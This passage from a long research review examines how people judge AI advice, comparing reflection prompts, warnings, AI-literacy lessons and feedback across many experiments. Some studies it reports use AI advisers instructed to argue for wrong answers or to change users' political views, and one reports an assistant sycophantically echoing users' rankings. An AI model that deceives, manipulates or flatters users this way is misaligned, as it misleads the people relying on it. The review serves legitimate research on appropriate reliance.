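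He and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the exercise discredited the highlights. Participants repeatedly learned that the highlighted words were misleading, so any verdict based on such highlights would look weaker, even a correct one. This explanation seems at least as plausible as the one based on error rates, because it doesn't require participants to change their estimate of the AI's accuracy. The experiment wasn't designed to distinguish between the two.

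In a representative practice set of eight reviews, the AI would have got only one or two wrong, leaving people few errors to practise on. One compromise, which He and colleagues did not try, would be to keep the extra errors but tell people that the set contains more of them than usual.

The reviews that the AI got wrong may also have looked much like the others, in which case practice couldn't have helped anyone spot them. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) tested lessons built around rules for when to rely on an AI. On one task, people who took the lessons were 5.4% more accurate than those who didn't, but the lessons made no difference to accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions. So practice doesn't always backfire, but it only helps if the AI's errors follow a pattern that people can pick up.

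### Telling people to be sceptical

Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau tried a much simpler intervention in the Paderborn experiments described in *Interacting with fallible AI*. They told people to stay sceptical and review each piece of advice. The advice got much worse partway through, so if a plain reminder that an AI is fallible improves judgement, it should have helped here.

The researchers ran two image tasks, each once in the laboratory and once online, with 61 laboratory and 70 online participants in total. In one task, people sorted geometric shapes into two types, using a rule about colour, proportions and curvature that they had to work out from examples. In the other, they judged whether pictures of faces, objects and scenes were real or AI-generated. Everyone first sorted 216 images alone, then came back on another day to sort 216 with advice from a supposed AI. The advice was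 right about 90% of the time for the first 72 images. Its accuracy fell to 75%, then 60%, then 45% over the next three blocks of 24, and returned to 90% for the last 72.

Advice raised people's d' for sorting the images by 0.85 (95% interval 0.78 to 0.93) in the group that had read the sceptical instruction and by 0.89 (0.82 to 0.95) in the comparison group. The intervals overlap heavily. Peters and Scharlau then analysed right and wrong advice separately.

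| | Sceptical instruction | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in d' when the advice was right | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Loss in d' when the advice was wrong | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Only the first row shows a clear difference. The sceptical group benefited slightly less from good advice, and any extra protection against bad advice was too small to distinguish from none. Critics expect this pattern, but the effect is tiny.

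The effect also varied between experiments. The instruction appeared to help with the shapes in the laboratory and to hurt with the same shapes online, while the two groups were close on real and fake pictures. It did not noticeably change how often people followed the advice, and the statistical analysis favoured no difference over some difference by about 14 to 1. TRR 318, the Paderborn research centre that the experiments belong to, announced that calls for scepticism tend to worsen performance. In the same announcement, Peters says the instruction had hardly any impact on how people used the advice, which seems a fairer summary.

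The comparison group's instructions weren't entirely neutral either, because they encouraged people to use the AI's classifications. Participants also had other ways to find out that the AI was failing. Their stated trust fell while it was failing and did not recover afterwards, although their performance did. A sentence they read before the first of 216 images may therefore have had little additional effect.

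A reminder attached to every answer might have a larger effect. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested one with 400 people, who answered two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated how many beans were in two jars, first alone and then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. For one group, the advice always ended with a reminder to verify it. Other groups saw the model's uncertain words highlighted or got reasoning without the final answer.

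On the logic questions, highlighting and unstated answers both made people better at sticking with their own answer when the advice was wrong. They also seemed to make people follow less of the right advice, though that drop could have been chance. People who saw the plain reminder followed less wrong advice and more right advice, and their overall appropriate reliance improved significantly. None of the three improved appropriate reliance on the jars. One success among several comparisons may be luck, and two logic questions are too few to support a firm conclusion, but the result does count against the idea that warnings can only make people more cautious.

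### People who already turn down good advice

Critics can also point out that people are already cautious before anyone asks them to reflect. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, people who disagreed with an AI mostly rejected its advice even when it was right. Making them more cautious would probably lead them to reject even more good advice.

Berger and colleagues compared this with a procedure in which nobody has to judge AI advice. A person and the AI each answer independently. If they agree, that answer stands; if not, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The researchers used people's recorded answers to calculate how accurate this would have been. The procedure was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall.

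They attribute the advantage to people not telling right advice from wrong well enough and not taking enough of the advice they receive. The published averages suggest that taking too little advice explains most of the advantage.

| When the first person and the AI disagreed | Person decides after seeing the advice | Second person breaks the tie |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right: final answer sided with it | 34% | 71% |
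| AI was wrong: final answer sided with it | 20% | 53% |
| d' | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| c | 0.63 | −0.31 |

The second person was hardly better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. The procedure helped because it accepted the AI's answers far more often, and the AI was right in 77% of all cases. Of the answers people would have refused, it accepted roughly eight right ones and about four wrong ones per 100 cases.

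One of the ten datasets uses the same collection of hotel reviews as He and colleagues' experiment. In that dataset, the AI was right 87% of the time and people on their own 51%, and Berger and colleagues calculate that accepting more advice would have been enough to close the gap. With book reviews, where people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, accepting more advice would not have helped, and people needed to get much better at telling good advice from bad.

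The procedure can't replace a better-informed user, because it needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. It also needs tasks with a fixed set of answers, so it is of little use for summarising a lease, for example. None of the ten datasets includes a test of reflection, so although they show that more caution would be a mistake for many people, they can't show whether reflection makes people more cautious.

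Quiz teams also leaned toward relying on AI too little. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help missed 3.9% of their chances to benefit from it, and it misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. Both rates are low, and they varied by team. One strong team used the AI too little, while a weak one used it too much.

All of this depends on the AI's advice being good. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which the advice was usually wrong. Access to it nearly stopped people from admitting they didn't know. When no money was at stake, they answered more questions than people without AI but got far fewer right, so some must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out. Any caution would have helped them, even if they couldn't tell which advice was bad.

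### The reply: ask about the answer in hand

Supporters of reflection can accept most of these results and still deny that they count against reflection prompts. A general warning such as "Be careful with chatbots" applies equally to every answer, so it can only make people more or less willing to accept answers overall. A question about one answer leads people to check it, and what they find depends on whether the answer is good. If the tenant is asked "Which clause says one month?", they can find that clause only if the summary is right.

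*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews studies of how people deal with false statements from chatbots and finds that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another, discrediting AI as a source made people more sceptical of it in general, but specific pieces of AI-generated misinformation influenced them as much as before.

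The best evidence for the second half is the writing experiment in *Think Before You Accept*, where students who had to justify each decision accepted far fewer flawed suggestions and no fewer sound ones. The instructors introduced the activity as preparation for a class discussion and did not ask anyone to evaluate the suggestions critically. Ren's three questions were also about single answers, but the figures are too inconsistent to add much.

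The reply can also explain He and colleagues' result. Their participants examined specific answers during practice, but nothing prompted them to do so in the reviews that followed, so they carried over only a general impression that the AI makes mistakes. In a fair test, participants would have been prompted to examine each verdict through the final review.

Even objections to specific answers can make people reject more good advice. The AI devil's advocate in the *Beyond Recommender* experiment had this effect, perhaps because it gave people objections instead of having them think of their own.

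The reply doesn't address critics' further point that any prompt becomes less useful as the AI improves. In the writing experiment, where half the suggestions were flawed, students who gave reasons still rejected one sound suggestion in seven and accepted 41% of the flawed ones. If those rates stayed the same with a better AI, accepting everything unread would lead to more correct decisions once more than about 81% of the suggestions were sound. If 95% were sound, then for every 100 suggestions the students would lose about 13 sound ones to avoid three flawed ones. That is worth it only if accepting a flawed suggestion does at least four and a half times as much harm as losing a sound one. An invented reference in a submitted proposal probably does that much harm, but a clumsy sentence doesn't.

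## The case that people need to be told what an AI does well and badly

On a third view, people need to be told what an AI does well and badly, whether through a lesson, a notice on the screen or the AI itself. Reflection may help them apply this information, but a reflection prompt can only draw on what they already know. Suppose the tenant's chatbot is reliable on ordinary clauses but often gets dates and sums wrong. If nobody has told her this, she can think about the summary all evening without finding a reason to check the notice period first.

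The writing experiment in *Think Before You Accept* gives this view some support, since few of the students noticed that a theory was made up. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021) offers a more direct test. Its AI was synthetic, so the researchers knew exactly which kinds of case it got wrong. Participants worked through examples and described where they thought the AI was weak or strong. The team's later paper, *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, reports that only half of them got the pattern right, and that this half then performed significantly better than the rest. So a correct account is useful, and people often form a wrong one even after studying examples and thinking about them. But even participants who had drawn accurate lessons often failed to follow them.

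Most people already know that AI makes mistakes. In May 2025, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 1,503 people in the United States for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), and 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Respondents disliked general warnings about mistakes and reacted better to guidance on checking results. If this position is right, the useful facts are about where AI makes mistakes.

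### An AI that reports its own weak spots

In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) built an AI that could estimate where it was likely to err. The task was to judge whether a person in California earned more or less than $80,000 a year from a table of facts such as age, education and weekly working hours. The AI was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, and it was right 80% of the time.

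The researchers then trained another decision tree on the AI's record, this time to predict whether the AI would get a case right rather than to predict income. The tree sorted people into groups with similar characteristics, and users saw the AI's success rate within the relevant group. The tree was not very accurate. It scored 66% on data with equal numbers of right and wrong AI predictions, where guessing would score 50%.

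The 272 participants, recruited online, formed five groups. One worked without AI. The other four all saw the AI's answer, but with different information:

- nothing else;
- a statement at the start that the AI was right 80% of the time;
- the AI's confidence in each answer;
- the AI's accuracy for similar people, next to its overall accuracy of 80%.

Everyone did ten practice cases and then forty for a bonus, and learned after each one whether they had been right. The AI was wrong on eight of the forty. The researchers chose these eight so that the figure on the screen was below 80% for four, a useful warning, and above 80% for the other four, which was misleading.

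Participants who worked alone got 78.0% right. Scores were 79.0% with the AI's bare answer, 79.6% with the general statement, 82.5% with confidence figures and 81.5% with accuracy for similar people. The last two groups did significantly better than people without AI, but comparing them with the bare-answer group is fairer because it isolates the effect of the extra information. Showing accuracy for similar people added 2.5 points over the bare answer, which could easily be chance given the spread of the scores (t is about 1.4).

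The effect on what people accepted is clearer. The table shows acceptance rates calculated from the published regressions for a participant of average age who got about 7.7 of the ten practice cases right, roughly the average implied by the results.

| Share of AI answers accepted | Bare answer | With confidence | With accuracy for similar people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 93% | 96% | 97% |
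| AI wrong, low figure shown | 62% | 50% | 48% |
| AI wrong, high figure shown | 84% | 94% | 91% |

Discrimination (d') rises from about 0.8 with the bare answer to 1.2 with confidence figures and 1.3 with the self-assessment. These are estimates, and the rates in the last column imply a score closer to 83%, while participants achieved 81.5%. People mostly followed the confidence figures, rejecting more wrong answers when the figure was low and accepting more of them when it was high, so the information helped only as far as it was accurate.

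Behzad and colleagues conclude that the self-assessment calibrated trust slightly better than a plain confidence score did. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they accepted either kind of wrong answer, so a plain confidence score may work just as well. The groups also did not differ significantly on a questionnaire about how much they trusted the AI and whether they thought it could recognize its limits.

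This also hardly counts as an account of the AI's strengths and weaknesses, because participants saw a figure such as 82.5% but never the tree or any reason why the AI might be wrong. Someone who learns that an AI is bad at judging part-time workers, for example, can still use that fact when the display is gone, which isn't true of a figure shown next to an answer.

### Labels on the difficult cases

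In an earlier experiment, reported in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023), 225 people each did one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images or identifying birds. Some worked alone, some saw answers from a mock AI, and some also saw labels on ten of the thirty cases stating how accurate the AI was on cases of that type. Seven of the AI's eight errors were in those ten cases, so people who believed the labels knew where to expect nearly all of its errors.

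In the bird and review tasks, people with labels were significantly more accurate than people without AI. In the satellite image task, where people alone were right about 90% of the time, nothing helped. People with labels did not do significantly better overall in any of the three tasks than people who saw the same AI answers without labels. In their review, Blanchard and colleagues say these labels improved appropriate reliance across three domains, which overstates the results.

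The results for two woodpecker species are more informative than the overall scores. People working alone could tell red-bellied woodpeckers from red-headed ones fairly well. They did worse when they saw the AI's answers, because the AI kept confusing the two species, but recovered when they also saw the label describing this error, which let them use an ability they already had.

The label did not, however, make participants significantly more accurate on reviews with more than three exclamation marks, where the AI was right only 20% of the time. Each review was either genuine or fake, so participants could have been right on 80% of these reviews by reversing the AI's verdict. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that participants didn't know what to do once they had learned that the AI was probably wrong. Knowing where an AI fails is most useful to people who can work out the right answer themselves,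 or who at least realise they can infer it.

### A workshop for French pupils

Schools can teach pupils about AI's weaknesses, even though they usually can't offer accuracy figures for individual answers. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested a two-hour workshop with pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French middle school. The workshop covered how language models generate text, why they sometimes give wrong or incomplete answers, and why a fluent answer still needs checking. The pupils discussed common faults in AI answers as a class. Then, in small groups, they received a goal and a first prompt, predicted whether the prompt would produce a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary.

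Two days later, the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot, mostly GPT-4o mini. The analysis covers 76 pupils who had attended the workshop and 40 who had not. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. The pupils didn't know that three of the six prompts left out some of the information the chatbot needed. The researchers recorded whether pupils used the suggested prompt, whether they thought the chatbot's answer was correct and whether they asked it anything further. GPT-4o marked the pupils' final written answers after the researchers had checked its marking against human marking.

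| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Used a good suggested prompt | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Used an incomplete suggested prompt | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Asked a follow-up after using an incomplete prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |
| Final score (out of 20) | 10.3 | 11.4 |

The workshop group was significantly less likely to use incomplete prompts and about twice as likely to ask a follow-up question after using one. Their judgements of the chatbot's answers also reflected the quality of the prompt more closely, which suggests they were better at noticing a poor answer. The rise in pupils' ability to tell good prompts from incomplete ones (d' from 0.28 to 0.53) was not statistically significant. Clerc and colleagues therefore think the workshop mainly made pupils act on their doubts, and only secondarily helped them notice problems.

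Pupils who had not taken the workshop scored about 4 points lower on problems where they replaced a good prompt than on problems where they kept one. Workshop pupils showed no such drop, apparently because they could write a decent prompt of their own. This matters for the critics' argument about caution, because caution does less harm when people have been taught a good alternative.

The evidence has some weaknesses. The researchers assigned whole classes by timetable, so the workshop classes may already have been better at science. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. The workshop also combined facts about language models with practice in using them, so it is unclear from the results which part worked.

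Training can also improve the answers people receive, as distinct from their judgement of those answers. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, had 60 people rank items for survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant. The AI tended to echo the participant's own ranking, so people who started with a poor ranking received poor advice. Training in how to write prompts reduced this echoing and improved the advice, but the advice still contained some of the participants' errors. These results are preliminary, but they suggest that people are unlikely to discover, by reflecting on an answer, that the AI may be agreeing with them because they gave their view first.

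### Reminders, highlights and missing answers

In 2024, Bo and colleagues compared interventions using GPT-4o, a model that is now mainly of historical interest. The study is still useful because it compared a more informative display, which marked in red or pink the words to which the model had assigned a low probability, with a bare reminder to verify the advice.

The advice was wrong half the time by design. The table gives the rates for the law school questions and the d' and c calculated from them. It covers only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. The last row is for people who got the model's reasoning without its final answer.

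| | Followed right advice | Resisted wrong advice | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 44% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 56% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Answer left unstated | 58% | 63% | 0.53 | 0.06 |

The reminder improved discrimination and barely changed caution, while highlighting mostly changed caution. This fits poorly with the view that people need facts, because the reminder gave none about GPT-4o's strengths or weaknesses, while the highlights gave real information from inside the model.

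The highlights may have shown where the model was unsure of its wording, not where its advice was likely to be wrong. A model can be unsure of a word simply because a synonym would fit equally well, and being confident in every word doesn't make its answer correct. Bo and colleagues told participants that the coloured words were uncertain but didn't explain how the colours had been worked out. People who took the colours as a sign of errors would have doubted good advice whenever the model was unsure only about wording.

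With the jars of beans, the reminder barely changed d', which was 0.56 with ordinary advice and 0.57 with the reminder, counting people as following the advice if they moved more than halfway towards it. An argument about a logic question is easier to check than an estimate of how many chickpeas are hidden behind the others, so a reminder to verify may only work when people have some way of verifying.

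### Puppart and Aru's experiment in Estonia

The most discouraging result for this position comes from Puppart and Aru (2025), *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. They randomly assigned 36 Estonian school leavers, aged 18 or 19, to read one of two texts about ChatGPT. The shorter text described its strengths, such as understanding context, working in many languages and automating routine work. The longer one repeated this, then explained how ChatGPT predicts words, how to write prompts and where it goes wrong, with screenshots of real mistakes. It ended with tips, such as asking the same question several times and checking facts elsewhere. Students spent an average of 4.3 minutes on the longer text and 0.9 on the shorter one.

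The students then worked on eight maths puzzles, each with a screenshot of a solution by GPT-4o. Four solutions were right and four were wrong. For each puzzle, students decided whether to use ChatGPT's answer, and those who declined chose from four other options.

| | Strengths only (17 students) | Strengths, workings, weaknesses and tips (19 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 55.9% | 48.7% |
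| Right answers rejected | 19.1% | 36.8% |
| d' | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| c | −0.51 | −0.15 |

The drop in accepted errors was not statistically significant, but the rise in rejected right answers was (p = 0.025). Puppart and Aru don't report d', but it follows from the group averages. Students who read the shorter text accepted 80.9% of right answers and 55.9% of wrong ones. Those who read the longer text accepted 63.2% and 48.7%. So:

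shorter text: d' = z(0.809) − z(0.559) = 0.874 − 0.148 ≈ 0.73

longer text: d' = z(0.632) − z(0.487) = 0.337 + 0.033 ≈ 0.37

On these figures, learning about ChatGPT's weaknesses roughly halved the students' ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The share of sound decisions fell from 62.5% to 57.2%.

The halving of d' is very uncertain because each student judged only four right and four wrong answers, and each group had fewer than twenty students. Based on the spread of their scores, the 95% interval for the change in d' runs from a fall of about 1 to a rise of about 0.3. The experiment is reasonable evidence that the longer text made students reject more good answers. It provides no evidence that the text improved their judgement, and too little to establish that the text damaged it.

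The longer text may simply have put students off ChatGPT. Puppart and Aru doubt this, because a general aversion should have reduced over-reliance too. However, students' acceptance of wrong answers did fall by 7 percentage points, and a sample this small could easily miss a real effect of that size. The rise in c also fits a general aversion.

They recommend that future lessons also cover ChatGPT's strengths and the types of task on which it is reliable. Both groups had already read about its strengths, so adding praise is unlikely to be enough. Covering the types of task is better advice, because the passage on strengths was mostly about language and convenience and did not help students decide when to believe a solution to a maths puzzle.

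### Why some lessons worked and others did not

The longer text may have failed because it did not help students tell right answers from wrong ones. It correctly warned that ChatGPT can get mathematics and logic wrong, but all eight puzzles involved both, so the warning applied equally to the four right answers and the four wrong ones. It also told students that errors are unpredictable, which gave them even less to look for. By contrast, the labels in the experiment by Cabrera and colleagues covered only a third of the cases but seven of the eight errors. A warning about maths might have worked as well as those labels in a test that mixed puzzles with other tasks, such as translations.

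This suggests that a fact about an AI is specific enough if it distinguishes right answers from wrong ones in the work a person is doing. "Chatbots get figures wrong" could help the tenant find the mistake in a long summary, but it would be no help to an accountant whose document is all figures.

One large experiment seems to contradict the preference for specific facts. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a chatbot that was trying to change their minds. Some first read that language models can follow instructions to persuade and may present only one side of an issue. In the second of two studies, others also read which side the chatbot would take. The warnings cut the change in people's attitudes by about 48%, and the specific warning was not measurably better than the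 general one. Trust in generative AI did not fall significantly.

The general warning may have worked because it told people something new. Most people know that chatbots make mistakes, but fewer may have considered that someone could instruct one to win them over. The warning also applied to the whole conversation, so people didn't have to work out which parts to distrust. The outcome was a change in opinion, which is neither right nor wrong, so someone who resisted every argument would look like a success even if some of the arguments were sound. Orchinik and Rand recognise this problem and call for research on making people more discerning, not just more sceptical.

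Practice may matter as much as content. The French pupils practised for much of two hours, whereas the Estonian students read for a few minutes and couldn't use most of the tips, because they had screenshots and no live chatbot. The traffic-light task in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* allows a closer comparison. Everyone received a card with the AI's accuracy overall and on various types of picture. People who had only the card were right 77.2% of the time with the AI's help, no better than people working alone. Those who also took lessons reached 82.6%. In each lesson, they tried an example, found out whether they and the AI had been right, and read a rule about when to rely on the AI in similar cases.

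The card was partly useless because participants couldn't tell which line applied to the picture they were judging. For instance, it listed the AI's accuracy as 62% on pictures with one to four traffic lights and 86% on pictures with none, but participants had to decide whether a blurred picture contained a traffic light at all. Facts about an AI need to refer to something people can see before they know the answer.

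People who practiced with feedback but weren't told the rules reached 80.4%, which was not significantly better than the card alone. But the difference between the two kinds of lesson was small, and they used different examples, so the benefit of the lesson with rules can't be attributed to the rules alone. Practice also brought no large benefit in the debugging exercise with hotel reviews.

Some of the disagreement comes from what researchers measured. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who played the part of a language model in training rated their own AI literacy higher afterwards than a control group did. The Estonian students who read the longer text also felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but they judged its answers no better. They rated their knowledge of its limitations about the same as the other group did, perhaps because they already knew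 the general points. The French study measured useful habits, such as asking a follow-up question, but only indirectly measured whether pupils could tell right answers from wrong ones. The experiments by Behzad and colleagues and by Bo and colleagues measured responses to both right and wrong answers, and they offer the best evidence that information or a reminder can help people tell the two apart. However, the reminder was an instruction to check the answer, shown next to each one, so supporters of reflection could reasonably claim that result as evidence for their own view.

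Describing an AI's strengths and weaknesses also requires data on when it is right and wrong. Behzad and colleagues could train a decision tree on the AI's mistakes because they had census records with the right answer for 196,665 people. Nobody has a comparable record for a chatbot's summaries of leases. Even a good description can go out of date when a developer changes the model. Cabrera and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis after each update and giving users new descriptions, which is practical for an AI that does one task but much harder for a chatbot that people use for many different tasks.

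## Whether people can learn an AI's reliability without seeing which answers were wrong

A tenant who is asked to reflect on the strengths and weaknesses of a chatbot she has used for a year has to rely on her experience, because she has no list of its mistakes. That experience helps only if she found out when the chatbot was wrong. If it gave her the wrong notice period for her last flat and the landlord let it pass, she remembers the answer as correct. Supporters of reflection assume that people learn useful things about an AI by using it. Those who think people need to be given facts about it doubt this.

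### An adviser that was always wrong

The most direct test is *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, which Cameron Jones and colleagues published in November 2026. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. Intuition was a poor guide to the questions, and average scores were close to 50%. Participants then discussed five of the questions, for up to five minutes each, with an adviser instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was correct. Participants had read that the adviser might not always be correct and that they should think critically.

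In the first four conversations, which established the adviser's track record, a helpful adviser argued for the right answer four times, a mixed one twice and an unhelpful one never. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant's original answer, and the researchers counted how often participants switched.

GPT-4.5 was the adviser in the first three experiments. The first two, with 123 and 128 American undergraduates, differed only in that participants learned the right answer after each conversation in the first but not in the second. Both ended on a question the participant had felt unsure about. The third experiment randomly assigned 420 undergraduates to feedback or no feedback. It ended on the question each participant had got right with the most confidence, so the adviser's last answer was always wrong. About half of these participants had no conversation and saw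 only a one-line hint stating "the correct answer".

| Share who switched to the adviser's last answer | Helpful record | Mixed record | Unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure, feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Sure and right, feedback | 67% | – | 21% |
| Sure and right, no feedback | 38% | – | 48% |
| Sure and right, hint with feedback | 25% | – | 6% |
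| Sure and right, hint without feedback | 19% | – | 16% |

When people got feedback, they relied far more on an adviser that had been right than on one that had been wrong. Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times. The second experiment could have missed a difference because nearly everyone switched, but fewer people did in the third, which made a difference easier to detect. In that experiment, the odds of switching with feedback were about 12 times as high for the helpful adviser as for the unhelpful one. Without feedback, the upper end of the 95% interval for that ratio was about 1.6.

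The hints show the same pattern at a lower level. People seem to have been learning how reliable the adviser's answers were, which doesn't require a conversation. In the fourth experiment, 263 people recruited online received feedback, as well as advice from either GPT-5 or another participant. In the last round, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of the people it advised after a perfect record and 55% after a mixed one. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference that could be chance.

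### Errors that people noticed and did not use

Participants without feedback noticed some of the errors. In the early conversations of the third experiment, when the adviser disagreed with them, it persuaded them 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Yet people who had just heard four wrong arguments were no more wary in the last round. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

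The best support for reflection in these experiments is that people had evidence against the adviser that they weren't using. A question such as "How often has it told you something you knew was wrong?" might have made them use it, but nobody tested that. Another sign that reflection might help is that people who enjoy effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade, whereas people who rated themselves as more expert in the subject were not.

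But participants had little evidence to reflect on. In the second experiment, they rated how often the adviser had been wrong on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 3.0 for the helpful adviser and 4.0 for both the adviser that was wrong half the time and the one that was always wrong. Participants had noticed a problem with the last two advisers but couldn't tell them apart.

The experiments probably make learning without feedback look harder than it usually is. Someone who is right more often than not can judge an adviser partly by whether it agrees with her on things she is sure of. Jones and colleagues removed this clue by picking early questions on which each participant had been confidently right twice and confidently wrong twice, so every adviser agreed with the participant exactly half the time. They cite an earlier experiment by Pescetelli and Yeung in which people learned to tell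 good advisers from bad without feedback, apparently by using agreement. The adviser in the Jones experiments was also trying to mislead, and a chatbot that is wrong without trying to mislead might defend its answer less skilfully.

How much people can learn unaided also depends on what they already know. *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) followed people as they used a speech translator. Fluent and intermediate speakers formed a more accurate picture of its errors over time, while people with only basic language skills struggled. Missing words and garbled sounds were the easiest errors to notice, and errors about the topic were the hardest. Similarly, the tenant would notice if a summary stopped halfway, but she couldn't tell from reading it whether "one month" should have been "two months".

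### What feedback teaches

Feedback taught participants how much to trust the adviser overall, but not which of its answers to trust. In signal detection terms, it changed their caution but left their discrimination close to zero. In the last round of the first experiment, the adviser persuaded people 76% of the time when it was right and 82% when it was wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. Their accuracy on that question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it.

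A good record even made people easier to mislead. In the third experiment, 67% of people who had seen the adviser proved right four times gave up a correct answer they had been about 95% sure of, compared with 38% of people who had met the same adviser without feedback. Following an adviser with a perfect record is generally sensible, but it leads people astray when the adviser is wrong.

In pooled data from the four experiments, the language models succeeded 81% of the time with true answers and 71% with false ones (a d' of about 0.3), counting only rounds where the adviser's record could not explain the difference. Nearly all of that difference came from people who had started out confident. In the fitted model, the difference was about 1 percentage point for someone who was 50% sure and 17 points for someone who was 90% sure. People mostly consult chatbots about things they are unsure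 of, where they are least able to tell true answers from false ones.

Four straight errors are also an unusually clear record. A person would need to check roughly 130 answers to tell an AI that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 90% of the time, with a 5% chance of mistaking either one for the other. The exercise by He and colleagues gave feedback on only eight hotel reviews, which may be one reason it failed.

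People revise their beliefs about an AI's reliability slowly, even with feedback on every answer. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people each worked with an AI on 30 problems in grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each problem, they learned whether the AI had been right and rated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of cases, the rating did not change.

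This may look like stubbornness, but the benchmark that the researchers used suggests a milder explanation. Suppose a person starts with a belief p that the AI will be right, and the belief carries as much weight as S past observations. After c successes and f failures, the belief should be:

(S × p + c) / (S + c + f)

With p at 70% and S at 10, one success should raise the belief to 73% and one failure should lower it to 64%. Many people would round their ratings, which would hide a change of 3 points. Ratings were more likely to change when the result was more surprising, and those that changed did so by about as much as the formula prescribes. Biswas and colleagues warn that an unchanged rating doesn't prove that the person learned nothing.

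### Which errors people remember

People don't weigh all the errors they see equally. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, asked 364 people to imagine being either military operators looking for security risks or social media moderators protecting children. Each saw an AI classify 14 images. Some groups saw no errors, while the others saw one harmless image flagged as dangerous, either first, last or at a random point. A separate group of 117 people had already sorted the possible errors into severe and mild.

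Everyone who saw an error saw an AI that was right 13 times out of 14. But trust averaged 2.72 on a scale from 1 to 5 when a severe error came last, and 3.35 when a mild error came last. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

Trusting an AI less after a severe error is reasonable, because severity is some indication of how much harm the next error could do. The error's position is almost uninformative, so its effect on trust is more worrying, though it was small. Average trust was 3.01 when the error came last and 3.11 when it came first. The particular drop in trust after late, severe errors was clear only in the military scenario, and across both scenarios it was not significant (p = 0.08) once the researchers excluded the groups that saw no errors. They also measured only stated trust, so participants might have relied on the AI just as much.

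Still, the study suggests which experiences people would draw on in a reflection exercise. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people can give too much weight to striking experiences when they revise their beliefs. Someone listing a chatbot's weaknesses will probably put a rare mistake first if it embarrassed her at work the day before, and may leave out the chatbot's worst mistake if it happened months ago. One of Freel and colleagues' participants, who saw the AI get the first image wrong and the rest right, ended up calling it a "surprisingly really good AI tool".

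### From one question to another

Someone who remembers every error a chatbot has made still has to guess how it will do on new questions. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make this guess. Survey participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements across 79 kinds of task and trained a small language model to predict when people would change their minds.

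For most random pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimate. When they did, they revised it roughly as they would for a person. A correct answer to an easy question about colour barely changed their estimate for a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer made them doubt the AI on chemistry too. In general, people were more likely to revise their estimate after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%), according to the trained model.

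This reasoning works for judging people because someone who can't do easy things usually can't do related hard ones. That pattern doesn't hold for language models. Llama 2, a 2023 model, worked out an economic quantity correctly and then failed at basic arithmetic. It also kept track of footballers swapping positions in one question but not in another with almost the same wording. People who had seen the correct answers became more confident that Llama 2 would get the other questions right, but it got them wrong.

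A more capable model can therefore make more errors in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who sees the second model succeed at the harder calculus will probably trust it with all three. If she asks equal numbers of each, a third of its answers will be wrong, whereas she would use the first model only for arithmetic and see no errors. (She also gets right answers that the first model could never have given her, so the second may still be the better tool if she can check its work.)

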